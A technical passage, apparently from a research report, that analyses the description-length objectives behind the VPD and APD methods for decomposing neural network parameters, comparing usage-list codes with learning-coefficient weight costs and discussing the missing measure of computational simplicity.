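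VPD's frequency penalty favours the finer split. If a subcomponent's importances, each raised to the power p, add up to s over a batch, the penalty is proportional to

s log₂(1 + s)

For s = 1,000, this comes to 9,967. Splitting the subcomponent into two with s = 500 each lowers the total to 8,969, which saves about one bit per use. These numbers come from the reference.

Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, but they also give an information-theoretic reason for the logarithm. If one stores a subcomponent's weights with b bits of precision, the rounding error is proportional to 2^(−b). Suppose that an error δ raises the loss in proportion to δʳ on each input that uses the subcomponent and has no effect on other inputs. With N such inputs, the total damage is proportional to N · 2^(−rb), and keeping it below a fixed limit requires

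b ≥ (1/r) log₂ N + constant

For a quadratic loss, r is 2, so each weight needs an extra half bit whenever N doubles. This is the argument behind λ log n, applied to one subcomponent and the inputs that use it, a connection original to this reference. Each effective parameter needs ½ log₂ N bits, and together they need λ log₂ N bits.

But the precision argument gives no reason to split a subcomponent if the sender has to state its weights only once. Stating two subcomponents at nearly the same precision could take almost twice as many bits as stating one. The reason to split comes from the factor s in front of the logarithm, which in effect counts the bits for the weights again each time an input uses them. That makes sense if every input gets its own self-contained explanation, but not if all the explanations share one dictionary of components.

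### Grouping subcomponents into components

Bushnaq and colleagues also use description length to group subcomponents that belong together. They count a group as active at a position in a text if any of its members has an importance above 0.01 there. A division into k groups then has the cost

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is active and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. This is APD's code added up over the whole dataset.

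The two terms correspond to two imagined receivers. One has the full dictionary of components and needs only the indices of the active ones. The other wants to understand a single input in isolation, so it needs the weights of the active components, which take up space in proportion to their rank. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges a pair, picked at random with a strong preference for merges that give the shortest description length. It continues until one group remains, then returns to the point where further merging began to increase the description length.

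For two rank-one subcomponents that the network uses equally often, merging lowers the cost if

α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂ k) / 2

where c is the fraction of one subcomponent's uses in which the other is also active. (The paper's general formula for the cost of a merge contains the symbol for the number of shared uses where it needs the number of uses of the merged group. The condition above follows only from the latter.) With the 9,972 subcomponents that the language model uses, α = 1 merges two that share more than 13% of their uses. The threshold rises to 60% for α = 10 and to 94% for α = 100, by this reference's calculation. The choice of α can therefore change the resulting components a great deal.

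This description length also leaves out the bits needed to transmit the dictionary, because they become negligible for a large enough dataset. This report's own rough estimate supports this. At 16 bits per number, the subcomponents in use take between 245 million and 613 million bits, depending on which matrices they come from. An average position uses 205 of them, and listing their indices takes about 2,700 bits. The lists therefore take more bits in total than the dictionary after at most about 225,000 positions, and VPD's training covered 13 billion.

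### The two lengths side by side

The list of active subcomponents takes 2,700 bits for a single token of text. Encoding the token itself using the model's predictions takes only 3.9 bits on average (the model's loss of 2.71 nats), so the list is about 700 times as long as the encoded token.

A simpler network, invented for this reference, allows a direct comparison of the two description lengths. It has 100 components, each active on 1% of inputs independently of the others. Each component has 20 effective parameters, which gives it a learning coefficient of 10. The components' effects don't cancel, so their learning coefficients add up to λ = 100 × 10 = 1,000.

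With an efficient code, recording whether one component is active takes 0.081 bits on average, because the component is nearly always inactive. For all 100 components, this comes to 8.1 bits per input, or 8.1 million bits for a million inputs. (APD's code uses log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, for the index of the one component active on average. This is less than 8.1 bits because the code omits the number of indices in each list.) Describing the weights takes λ log n = 1,000 × 13.8, or about 13,800 nats (19,900 bits), for a million inputs.

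| Inputs | Usage lists (bits) | Weights, λ log n (bits) | Weights, adjusted for 1% use (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80,800 | 13,300 | 6,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,080,000 | 19,900 | 13,300 |
| 100,000,000 | 808,000,000 | 26,600 | 19,900 |

Every input needs its own list, so the total length of the lists grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The sender states the weights only once, although more data make it worth stating them more precisely. Doubling the number of inputs therefore adds 1,000 bits to the description of the weights but doubles the total length of the lists.

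The last column accounts for how rarely each component is active. If a component is active on only n/100 inputs, its weights need only the precision appropriate for n/100 inputs, so their description length is λ log(n/100). This adjustment subtracts λ log 100 whatever n is, so the formula for R_n includes it in the O(1) term. For a million inputs, it still removes a third of the total.

A receiver who already has the network and its decomposition wouldn't need the usage lists, because the receiver could work out which components are active on each input by running the network and testing which ones matter. The lists wouldn't help decode the data either, since the network's predictions already do that, so adding them to a two-part code would only make the message longer. The lists are useful to a person who wants to know which parts of the network to examine without doing the calculations.

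### Which length can choose a decomposition?

λ depends on the loss around the trained weights, and these weights are the same however one divides them into components. A careful decomposition, a split into random pieces and a single component equal to the whole network all have the same λ log n. The learning coefficient of the network therefore can't choose between them. Nor does it determine how sparsely the network uses its parts. If each of the 100 components were active on half of all inputs, the lists would take 100 bits per input instead of 8.1, but λ would still be 1,000 as long as the components' effects didn't cancel.

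The usage code can distinguish between decompositions, but the result depends on which code is used. For example, merging two rank-one pieces that are always active together shortens the description under APD's code, because that code encodes each index separately. A code that exploited correlations could specify the second index with no extra bits once the first was known, so merging would save nothing (this is the reference's own observation). Changing α can also reverse the preference for one large component over several small ones.

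This weakens the idea that minimum description length by itself picks out a network's true mechanisms. Someone first has to justify the choice of code, which depends on what the explanation is for. The ablation tests don't depend on the code, because they check whether removing supposedly unimportant components changes the output. But several decompositions may pass these tests, and the code then determines which one is preferred.

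### The missing measure of simplicity

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they are minimising a proxy. They ultimately want short descriptions of the computations in a forward pass, including the nonlinear steps, but with VPD they look for short descriptions of the weights that take part. They have no reason to think that their rank constraint and frequency penalty are the best choices. They say they lack "a principled, general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity of a parameter subcomponent" and call developing one an open problem.

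One candidate for the missing measure is the variation of the weight-refined learning coefficient that Braun and colleagues suggested in 2025, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't return to it when they discuss the gap. The Pythia experiments don't test it because they estimate λ for whole models.

The proposal is promising in at least one respect, as another of this report's own examples illustrates. Suppose a rank-one subcomponent contains two circuits that are never active together, each with 20 effective parameters, and that the circuits' learning coefficients add. If the description length for each input counts the rank it uses, it is 1 with or without splitting the subcomponent. If it instead counts the learning coefficient of the subcomponent used, it is 20 before the split and 10 after it. The learning coefficient would therefore favour splitting without a separate frequency penalty.

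This calculation relies on additivity, which can fail when components interact. It is also hard to carry out, since a single estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end GPU. Each estimate would take less time on a smaller model, but VPD would need estimates for thousands of subcomponents and would have to repeat them during training. The estimates would also need to be in a form that gradient descent can use.

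Even an accurate estimate of the learning coefficient that took little compute would measure only how precisely one has to specify a component's weights. Two components can need the same precision even if one simply adds its output to the rest and the other works through complicated interactions. A measure of computational simplicity would have to give these two components different values.
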